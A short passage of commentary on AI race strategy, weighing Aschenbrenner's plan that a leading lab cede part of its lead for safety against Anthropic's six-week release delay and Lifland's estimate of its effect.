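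Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader's willingness to give up part of its lead when safety requires it. Anthropic's delay is an early and rather weak test of this. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Aschenbrenner thought the leader might need to give up six months during an explosion, while afraid that its rival was about to overtake it.
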